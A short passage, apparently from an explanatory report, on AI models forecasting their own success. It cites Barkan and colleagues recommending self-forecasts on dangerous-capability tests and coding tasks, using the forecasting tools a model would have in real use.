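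But if a separate program can predict which of a model's actions will succeed, the model's poor self-knowledge no longer limits the whole system. Barkan and colleagues recommend continued testing, and suggest asking models to forecast their performance on tests of dangerous capabilities as well as on ordinary coding tasks. Such tests would be more informative if the model had the same forecasting tools it would have in real use.
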